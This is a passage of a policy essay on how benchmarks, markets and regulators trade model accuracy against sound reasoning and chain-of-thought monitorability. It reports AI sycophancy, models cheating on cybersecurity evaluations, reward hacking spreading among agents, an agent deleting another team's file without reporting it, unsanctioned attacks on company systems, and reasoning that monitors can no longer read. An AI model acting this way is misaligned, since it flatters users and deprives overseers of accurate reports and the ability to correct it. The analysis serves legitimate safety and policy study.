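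The Llama 4 release shows that a good leaderboard score can mislead. In April 2025, Meta announced that an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on the Arena, which put it in second place. The version that people could download was different, and it came 32nd when the Arena's operators tested it. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to suit human preferences. That version tended to write long, chatty answers full of emojis.

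The user preference studies found that people often rate a flattering assistant above a more accurate one. Training that makes a model less flattering could therefore lower its rank on a leaderboard of user votes, even if it made the model more accurate. A lab can't use such a ranking to work out how much its customers would lose from a one-point fall in accuracy.

### OpenAI withdraws an update that users liked

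In the same month, OpenAI had to weigh user approval against sound answers. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model praised users' ideas extravagantly and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The usual pre-release tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behaviour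 problems block a release even when the metrics looked good.

With the withdrawal, a leading lab gave up a measured advantage, although the advantage was in user approval rather than accuracy. The withdrawal also supports the argument about reputation, since the embarrassment was public and OpenAI reacted within days. But users could see the flattery and post examples of it, whereas patients can't see that a model has learned the asthma rule, so a hospital supplier would face much less public pressure.

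Pressure can also work the other way. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained about losing GPT-4o's manner that OpenAI soon restored the older model for paying subscribers.

### Scores that reward cheating

A model can score well for the wrong reasons even on a benchmark that doesn't use voting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on cybersecurity tasks that require finding a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules to reach the goal by an unintended route, such as searching the internet for the solution. The word does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

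Every model that AISI checked for cheating had attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat at a rate of 14.1%. AISI used another language model to look for cheating and regards its figures as minimums. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and knows of no successful cheating in the results it has published. Manual review takes time, and in the worst case an evaluator has to throw the results away.

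Cheating can raise an unreviewed score by far more than one point. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating multiplied some models' scores by as much as five. A model that never cheated and solved 35% of the tasks would be better than the average model but score 6.5 points lower.

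The 15-point difference may overstate how much a model would lose by not cheating, because some of the models may have cheated on tasks they could have solved legitimately. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to.

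Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST, the US standards institute, that found it in only 0.3% of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark. NIST still concluded that cheating on tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) was already becoming a problem for evaluators and could get worse as models got better at it.

A simple scoring rule shows what evaluators would have to do to make honesty pay. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and a cheat always passes unless a reviewer catches it, which happens with probability $d$. A pass scores 1, an honest failure scores 0 and a cheat that the reviewer catches scores $-k$. Honesty gives the higher expected score when

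$$p > (1 - d) - kd, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad d > \frac{1-p}{1+k}.$$

On a hard task with a 20% chance of honest success, reviewers who count a detected cheat as a failure must catch more than 80% of cheats to make cheating score worse on average than honest work. That threshold falls to 40% if they also deduct one point, and to 20% if they deduct three. But a larger deduction makes false accusations more harmful, and AISI had to revise its automatic reviewer several times to reduce them.

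Accepting whatever passes the visible tests can also encourage cheating among agents that work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen others' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% then cheated. A model's cheating rate when it works alone may therefore be a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave.

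### Whether low cheating costs rank

If honesty greatly reduced capability, the models that cheat least should rank low on other tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, allows a rough comparison. Its reward hacking test measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent must free up storage that several teams share. An agent cheated by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and it filed no report.

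| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which have low cheating rates, are also the strongest models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. AISI found no clear relation between capability and attempted cheating in its tests, and concluded that how a developer trains a model substantially affects how often it cheats. A lab can apparently reduce cheating a great deal without falling behind its competitors.

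But these comparisons don't show that training against cheating leaves scores unchanged. The labs with the lowest rates also have enormous computing budgets and strong research teams, and their models might have scored even higher with less of this training. Measuring its effect would require comparing two versions of the same model, one with the training and one without. The version with it would probably score lower on benchmarks that nobody reviews for cheating.

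The rates are also uncertain. Faisal gives the range for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the models near the top could easily change. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. A low rate on ordinary tasks may not carry over to other work. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Astra attempted forbidden attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than two older OpenAI models.

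The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is still far too large to be chance. A buyer who looks only at task scores would miss it, and it might cause them problems later. Faisal describes research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways.

### Tests that grade more than the final answer

A benchmark that grades the quality of the work rewards shortcuts less. Many coding tests run automatic checks on a model's changes to a program and count the changes as correct if they pass. A model can pass by writing code that handles only the cases in the checks, or code too tangled to maintain. A more demanding benchmark can instead grade whether the person in charge of the project would accept the change.

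In mathematics, models can score far lower when graders check their reasoning as well as their final answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade models' full proofs for problems from the 2025 US mathematical olympiad. Some of the models had done well in competitions that ask only for a number, but on the proofs the best model scored about 25% and all the others scored below 5%. Models have since become far better at proofs, but anyone choosing between them at the time by their final answers would have learned little about their reasoning.

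In the example with two labs, a stricter leaderboard could reverse the incentive. If it deducted points for correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, A's standard model might lose two points and its right-reasons model none. The right-reasons model would then score 94 and the standard one 93, so A could improve its rank by switching.

Judging whether someone would accept a piece of code is harder than running automatic checks, so scores based on that judgment probably contain more grading error and cost more to produce. They still measure only the finished work, so a model that has memorized a good solution gets full marks unless the leaderboard keeps replacing its questions.

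### OpenAI's Astra and readable reasoning

Most rankings do not show how much a lab chooses to let a model reason without writing anything down. Yet people who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought depend on that choice. In 2025, *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, acknowledged that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax" to keep the chain of thought useful.

In July of that year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described readable reasoning as a valuable but possibly fragile safeguard and asked the developers of leading models to consider how their decisions would affect it. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote the paper with others from AISI and independent research groups, so direct competitors were making the same request. The paper set no limit on how much readability a lab could give up and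 no penalty for doing so.

OpenAI continued to support the idea. In December 2025, it wrote that changes in training methods and data, or just larger models, might weaken this safeguard. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues called the safeguard an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy and released many of the company's tests for others to use.

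On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* put that commitment in doubt. It reported that a technique that had improved the model's performance would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth.

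An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the model can get only so far in a single step, so it writes down an intermediate result and uses that text as input for the next step. A model with recurrent depth passes the same token through some of its layers several times, so it can do more of the work before it writes anything. This saves computation but leaves less text for a monitor to read.

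OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also an author of the 2025 paper, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited their use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to such design changes, and promised more details about Astra later. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI also said Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that nobody had intended this.

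The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, the document that OpenAI published about the model's safety tests. On the company's standard tests, Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour, when the model did misbehave, than those of earlier models. The dispute was therefore mainly about the cause and how serious it was:

| Claim | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|
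| Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models | Confirmed, and described as unintentional |
| Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought | Confirmed in the system card |
| Astra uses recurrent depth | Its researchers said they had limited the technique's use |
| The technique made Astra's reasoning less transparent | Disputed |

Most of the early criticism depended on the report being accurate. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom Hashim quotes, thought that what it described might, if true, be the worst setback yet for AI safety and security. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the think tank AI Policy Network pointed out a practical drawback. In July, several OpenAI models had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, during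 a test, and reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could find out what had happened.

Several critics Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about what other labs would do next. If one lab gains from the technique, its rivals have a reason to adopt it and take it further, until nobody can follow their models' reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that Pachocki had also warned against such a race. Pachocki, Greenblatt and another critic, Daniel Kokotajlo, had all co-written the paper by Korbak and colleagues. People on both sides had therefore agreed on the danger a year earlier, but this did not settle what a lab should do when a design made its model cheaper to run and possibly harder to monitor.

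In the earlier calculation, better monitoring was worth up to ten cents per task to society but only one cent to a deployer that bore a tenth of the harm. If recurrent depth saved five cents per task and removed that benefit, a lab would gain four cents by adopting it, while society would lose five. Competition would strengthen the lab's incentive to adopt it, because a rival that did so could cut its prices by up to five cents per task. The amounts are invented, but the lab's interests would conflict with society's for any saving between one cent and ten.

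In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) provided some indirect evidence about the causes. It measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how far they can control what their chain of thought contains, since more of either would probably make monitoring harder. Models that had become better at predicting text during pretraining were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought, as were models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

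The study gives each side some support. Pachocki was right that better pretraining can make monitoring harder without any change in design. But some design changes also make it harder, as the critics feared. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect, and a company's research into its own disputed product deserves some caution. Still, the company reached an unflattering conclusion, that it expects its models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

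O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. If OpenAI's forecast is right, a lab could follow that rule only by holding back general improvements that its rivals would still make, or by finding other ways to monitor its models. A promise to avoid recurrent depth would protect only part of what monitors need. Labs that wanted to stop such a race would do better to agree on a minimum score in a shared test of monitorability. The score would reflect a decline from any cause, and each lab could find the cheapest way to meet the minimum.

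## Regulatory practice: how existing rules trade accuracy against sound grounds

Competing labs may never agree on a limit, but a public authority can set one for all of them. Authorities in medicine, lending and banking already decide how much performance a company may give up for some other benefit, or what it has to show beyond good results. Nobody wrote these rules for right-reasons training, and few contain a number, but they give some idea of how large a loss regulators accept and how often they leave the choice to the company.

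### Margins in medicine

Drug regulators accept that a new medicine may be slightly less effective than an old one if it has another advantage, such as milder side effects. The company has to show that the loss is smaller than a non-inferiority margin, which it sets before the trial. 2016 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes two steps for choosing the margin. The company first uses earlier trials to estimate how much better the old medicine is than a placebo, taking a cautious figure from the low end of the confidence interval. It then decides, on medical grounds, how much of that effect it is acceptable to lose. A common choice is to require the new medicine to keep at least half of the effect.

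Suppose an antibiotic cures 80% of patients and a placebo 60%, and earlier trials put the difference between 14 and 26 points. If a new antibiotic must keep at least half of the cautious figure, 14 points, the margin is 7. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, the new antibiotic cures 78% and the old one 80%. The measured loss is 2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 5.6. The worst plausible loss is below 7, so the new antibiotic passes. With only 200 patients in each group and the same measured loss, the interval would reach a loss of 10 points and the antibiotic would fail, so a company can't pass by running a trial too small to detect a loss.

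An authority could cap accuracy losses in the same way. The break-even formula gives the largest loss worth accepting, and a cautious authority would apply it to the low end of the estimated gain. In the earlier invented example, right-reasons training raises accuracy on unusual cases from 60% to 85%, 2% of cases are unusual, and an error in one of them is five times as bad as an error in an ordinary case. If the developer has tested each model on only 50 unusual cases, the gain could be as small as 8 points, so the cap would be 0.8 points. With 500 unusual cases, the gain is at least about 20 points, and the cap rises to 2.0 points.

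The developer has to show that the loss on usual cases is smaller than the margin. If both models answer the same 1,000 usual cases and the measured loss is one point, the true loss could be as large as 2.4 points, so the right-reasons model fails. With 4,000 cases, the upper limit falls to 1.7 points and the model passes. A developer who wants permission for a larger loss has a reason to collect unusual cases, which were scarce in many of the experiments.

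A model that loses 2.0 points might only break even. An authority that wanted to keep at least half of the benefit, as with the antibiotic, would set the margin at 1.0 instead. It would also have to choose the share of unusual cases by judgement, because no study gives a reliable long-run average.

Margins have known weaknesses. If each new product only has to come within the margin of the last one, small losses add up, which statisticians call biocreep. If five successors each lose one point, the fifth is five points below the original. The authority can prevent this by comparing every new model with the original. Careless testing can also help a product pass, because randomly mislabelled cases make two models look more alike than they are.

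Researchers have already used such a margin for AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) added an AI system as a third reader for 55,581 women at one Stockholm hospital, then compared combinations of readers. The researchers had decided beforehand that a combination could find up to 15% fewer cancers than two radiologists and still count as non-inferior. One radiologist and the AI system together found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The AI system alone found 246, with a confidence interval from 7% fewer to 4% more, so it was also non-inferior.

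The generous margin in that study would have allowed a true loss of up to 37 of the 250 cancers to save radiologists' time. The citizens' jurors, who mostly refused to trade accuracy for explanations in health care, might not have agreed to that. The study also took place in only one hospital, so it could not show how well the system would work in hospitals where a shortcut fails.

### What the FDA asks of AI devices

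Most AI devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows that they are as safe and effective as a device already on sale. This could be hard to show for a right-reasons model, because it may score slightly worse than its predecessor on ordinary test data.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers of AI devices test them on data that represent the intended patients. It wanted separate results for subgroups, for example by sex, age and race, and for different hospitals and equipment. It also recommended that developers plan how to detect drops in performance when patients or equipment change. A reviewer with such results could see, for example, that a model had lost one point of accuracy on average but gained 25 at hospitals with a different scanner. But the FDA set no general minimum for performance in the worst subgroup and did not specify how large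 a gain there would make up for a loss elsewhere, so its reviewers have to judge each device separately.

Since 2022, US law has also let device manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, their risks and how it will test them. Before retraining a model, a developer could use the plan to commit to the largest accuracy loss it will accept on usual cases and the smallest gain it will accept on unusual ones. That would amount to a non-inferiority margin that the developer could not adjust after seeing the results.

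### Lending: how much worse an alternative may be

US lending law has come closest to requiring companies to adopt a slightly less accurate model. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lending model can be illegal because of its effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) sets out three questions: whether the model disproportionately harms a protected group, such as applicants of one race; whether it serves a legitimate business need; and, if both are true, whether a less discriminatory alternative would still serve that need. Answering the third question requires deciding how much predictive performance a lender can lose before the alternative no longer meets the business need.

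Upstart runs a lending platform whose AI models use unusual information, such as where an applicant studied. The Student Borrower Protection Center, a consumer group, criticised this in 2020. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor. The monitor recommended searching for alternatives whenever a protected group's approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's. If lenders approved 60% of white applicants, the search would start when they approved fewer than 54% of Black applicants.

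Upstart's approval rates for Black applicants were low enough to trigger a search for an alternative model, and the monitor found one that would probably have narrowed the approval gap with an acceptable loss of accuracy. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so it never had to accept or reject that alternative. It adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but refused the proposed test for deciding when an alternative is good enough.

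Because nobody knows exactly how well a model will perform, the monitor estimated the range in which the existing model's performance would probably fall, which it called the uncertainty interval, and treated any alternative within that range as good enough. Upstart instead measured the difference between the existing and alternative models directly, along with the uncertainty in that difference.

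These methods can give opposite results. Suppose a lender tests two models on the same 10,000 past loans. The existing model predicts 95.0% of them correctly and the fairer one 94.7%. The existing model's score has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the fairer model falls within that margin and passes the monitor's test. But similar models make mostly the same mistakes. If the two disagree on only 70 loans, with the existing model right on 50 and the fairer one right on 20, the margin of error for the difference is only 0.16 points. The 0.3-point loss is then almost certainly real, and a lender that compares the models directly can reject the fairer one.

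Upstart was right that its comparison detects a difference more precisely, but a real loss can still be too small to matter. The monitor wanted to know whether the loss mattered and used the interval as a rough test, but the result depends on how many loans are tested. With 100,000 loans, the interval shrinks to about 0.14 points either way, and the same fairer model fails. Upstart's method has the same problem, since any loss becomes statistically significant if the sample is large enough. With a margin fixed in advance, more data would only make the measurement more precise.

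Upstart also said that it depended on money from lenders and investors who care a great deal about accuracy. Relman Colfax replied that lenders will rarely or never adopt an alternative if it must match the existing model's accuracy exactly, because they have already tuned the existing model for that measure. The potential alternative predicted defaults almost as well. Relman Colfax expected direct benefits for Upstart, but the effect on lenders and investors could hurt it in turn, so even the net effect on Upstart was unclear.

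Some lenders use a numerical threshold for acceptable performance loss. The monitor suggested that a lender that accepts a fall of up to 5% in a model's performance between the development data and later loans might accept the same fall in exchange for a less discriminatory model. The same argument would apply to right-reasons training. A hospital that lets a model's accuracy fall by two points before calling for an update would have little basis for rejecting a one-point loss that protects unusual patients.

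The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but thought that another court or regulator might require lenders to accept an even larger loss of accuracy.

### Weaker federal rules, and the difference between fairness and sound reasons

The legal pressure to search for alternatives has since weakened. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule, effective 21 July, that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulator had taken this view of the act, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it. The consumer group NCLC traces the change to an April 2025 executive order that told agencies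 to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

The practical effect of this is not yet certain. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may read the act differently. According to KPMG (2026), the Fair Housing Act and state disparate impact laws are unchanged. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules, and predicts lawsuits that could last years.

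The Fair Housing Act generally doesn't cover ordinary personal loans, so the pressure to use less discriminatory models for those loans now comes mainly from state laws. In a state without such a law, regulators may no longer expect a lender to accept any loss of accuracy in exchange for a less discriminatory model, even though no new evidence about the models has appeared.

Fairness and sound reasons overlap, but they are not the same. The monitor also looked for close proxies, which are variables that predict repayment solely or largely because they are correlated with a protected characteristic such as race. Such a variable would be both a shortcut and a legal problem. The monitor found no sign that any single variable was a proxy for race, but the gap in approval rates remained. Some variables could reveal whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor found no evidence that they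 predicted repayment for that reason. A model can therefore have sound reasons and still produce unequal results. A diagnostic model that relies on a scanner's image quality has unsound reasons, but it can still comply with discrimination law if it misleads doctors equally often for every group.

### Banking: good results are not enough

US bank regulators ask more directly about a model's reasons. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaces guidance from 2011. The new guidance describes two kinds of check a bank should make on an important model. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, including its assumptions, the choice of data and its developers' judgements.

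A bank's model might learn that customers of a certain broker seldom default, perhaps only because the broker screens them carefully. Outcomes analysis will look excellent until the broker stops screening, but a reviewer who asks why the broker matters could find the weakness beforehand. For models too complex to check against a theory, the Federal Reserve suggests measures of interpretability or comparison with other models. It also warns that even a sound and accurate model can be risky if a bank uses it for the wrong purpose, just as the asthma rule would be safe for an insurer to use but not for a doctor.

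The guidance doesn't specify how to weigh the two checks against each other. Each bank sets its own performance thresholds, and a reviewer who doubts a model's reasoning has to persuade colleagues who can point to the model's good results. The regulators do say that reviewers need enough independence and standing in the bank to bring about changes.

Their guidance is also limited in force and scope. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so it does not cover the language models whose reasoning is hardest to check. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for public comments on those systems.

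### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used for recruitment and credit scoring. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout a system's life. Providers must state the system's accuracy level in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance.

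The consistency requirement could matter most for models that rely on shortcuts. A model that is 95% accurate in the hospital where it was developed and 60% accurate after a change of scanner does not perform consistently. One that falls from 94% to 85% under the same change comes closer, so a provider could argue that the law justifies losing one point of accuracy in the original hospital. But the article doesn't specify what level of accuracy is appropriate or how much a provider may give up for robustness. Another provider could argue just as plausibly that 95% was appropriate and that nobody could have foreseen the new scanner.

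Technical standards are meant to settle such questions, but most don't exist yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Partly for this reason, the EU postponed the rules. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, 2026). Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

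Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and that the act still demands too much of high-risk systems. For accuracy losses, the more immediate problem is that providers can't tell what the act demands. A provider that wants to be safe may aim for the highest score on an ordinary test, because it has to publish that score. Whoever writes the missing standards could reduce this pressure by asking for two accuracy figures, one for usual conditions and one for unusual conditions.

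### What the EU code asks about reasoning

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the leading language models, already have separate duties. The European Commission has been able to enforce these since 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of the riskiest models can show that they comply by following the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Georgetown University's CSET stresses that the code is voluntary, though it may influence what people expect of developers elsewhere.

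A developer that signs the code sends the EU's AI Office a report by the time it releases a model. The report must cover anything that materially changes the risks, and the code gives the example of a chain of thought that becomes harder for people to read. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 working days if it trusts the developer's good faith, but the developer must then send an interim report that includes this information. The code also asks developers to give some independent evaluators free access to the chains of thought of their most capable models. It lists removing training data that might teach a model to write unfaithful chains of thought as an example of a safety measure.

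During the dispute over OpenAI's Astra, Constantin noted that the code requires developers to file with a named recipient what researchers had requested. Korbak and colleagues had made that request only a few days after the code appeared. But the filing does not limit how much readability a developer may give up. The developer must justify the remaining risk as acceptable, but it largely chooses the criteria and safety margin itself. It need only publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so customers may never learn that a model's reasoning has become harder to follow.

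### US commitments and the case for a firm limit

The United States relies on voluntary commitments for its leading AI companies. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards include a test of monitorability, auditors will be able to check whether a new model does worse on it than the last one. Otherwise each auditor will have to decide what to look for.

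O'Keefe and Winter propose a stricter rule, that capability must not come at the expense of scrutability. They argue that unmonitorable systems undermine accountability, and cite the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI agents also gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own systems, and Anthropic agents that sent a false tip to a real police department. Investigators who can't reconstruct why an agent acted will find it harder to establish who was at fault, so a loss of scrutability also weakens liability law.

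The problem with their rule is that it sets no limit on how much society should give up for scrutability. Suppose a new diagnostic model prevents 1,000 more serious errors a year than the older one, but its reasoning is harder to follow, so monitoring catches ten fewer. The rule would keep the older model, even though that means 990 more errors a year. Readable reasoning is also worth little where someone can check the result directly, as when a computer verifies a mathematical proof. Korbak and colleagues want to preserve readable reasoning, but they accept that monitors who rely on it miss some misbehaviour.

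This reply is convincing for a diagnostic model whose errors a hospital can count. It is much weaker for agents that act on real computer systems, because nobody knows how many attacks a monitor would have caught, and the developer making the estimate benefits if it is low. For those agents, a firm minimum level of readability makes more sense, even if it sometimes blocks a useful model. Regulators could let developers trade readability for capability where people can check the results.

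### Comparing the instruments

In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, the right-reasons model leaves the deployer 730 units worse off, while society as a whole gains 1,520. A rule corrects this mismatch if it makes the right-reasons model worth at least 730 units more to the deployer or bans the standard model.

| Instrument | When it closes the gap | Main cost | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
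| Disclosure | If customers or authorities act on the figures | Testing and paperwork | Choose flattering groups or describe changes vaguely |
| Minimum worst-group accuracy | If the standard model falls below the minimum | Collecting rare cases, and needless losses where such cases hardly ever occur | Define groups broadly or refuse difficult cases |
| Capped loss | If the company also has a duty to adopt the better model | A careful comparison of two models | Make little effort to find alternatives, or compare with a weak older model |
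| Liability | If injured people can prove what caused the harm | Lawsuits and insurance | Keep few records or shift the risk by contract |
| Purchasing rules | If the buyer bears the harm and is large enough to set terms | Independent tests | Tune the model to the buyer's test |

Disclosure is the least burdensome of these measures and the one regulators use most. It works well for the FDA, whose reviewers can refuse a device after reading its subgroup results. It is less effective where customers look only at one overall score, because a developer that publishes a poor result for unusual cases may lose no customers.

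A minimum worst-group accuracy works even if customers are inattentive. In the example, a minimum of 80% on unusual cases would rule out the standard model, which scores 60%, and allow the right-reasons model, which scores 85%. But the same minimum would apply however rare the unusual cases were. If they made up only 0.1% of cases, the right-reasons model would make 999 more errors on usual cases and 25 fewer on unusual ones, and society would be 874 units worse off. An authority should therefore set minimums only for groups that are common enough, or whose errors are serious enough, to pass the break-even test. It also has to count the cases that a model refuses, because a developer could otherwise reach almost any minimum by having the model refuse enough difficult cases.

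A cap on accuracy loss protects the public from a developer that gives up too much accuracy, and protects a developer that gives up a little from the charge that its product has become worse. But it does not require anyone to adopt a right-reasons model. The disparate-impact doctrine added a duty to adopt an alternative whose accuracy loss is within the acceptable limit. The Upstart dispute suggests that such a duty achieves little until someone sets that limit. The limit also needs regular review as methods improve.

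Liability has the advantage that no authority needs to know how much accuracy is worth giving up. In the example, the better model prevents 2,500 units of harm from unusual errors and adds 980 from usual ones, so a deployer that bears more than about 39% of the harm from unusual errors will choose it. Full liability would exceed that threshold if every injured person claimed, but if only one in three did, the deployer would keep the standard model. Claims are least likely where harm is hard to trace, as with the asthma rule. Requiring records of a model's predictions and reasoning would make liability work better, with modest storage costs and a modest loss of privacy.

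A large buyer can sometimes get a better model without a new law by paying the supplier extra. Suppose a supplier bears one-tenth of the harm from unusual errors, and a public health service bears the other nine-tenths because it treats the misdiagnosed patients. The better model is worth 2,250 units to the health service, and the supplier needs at least 730 to offer it, so any extra payment between those amounts leaves both better off. The health service would have to test models on its own unusual cases, keep those cases secret and replace them from time to time. A small clinic could not afford this testing, but it could buy the model the health service chose if its patients and equipment were similar.
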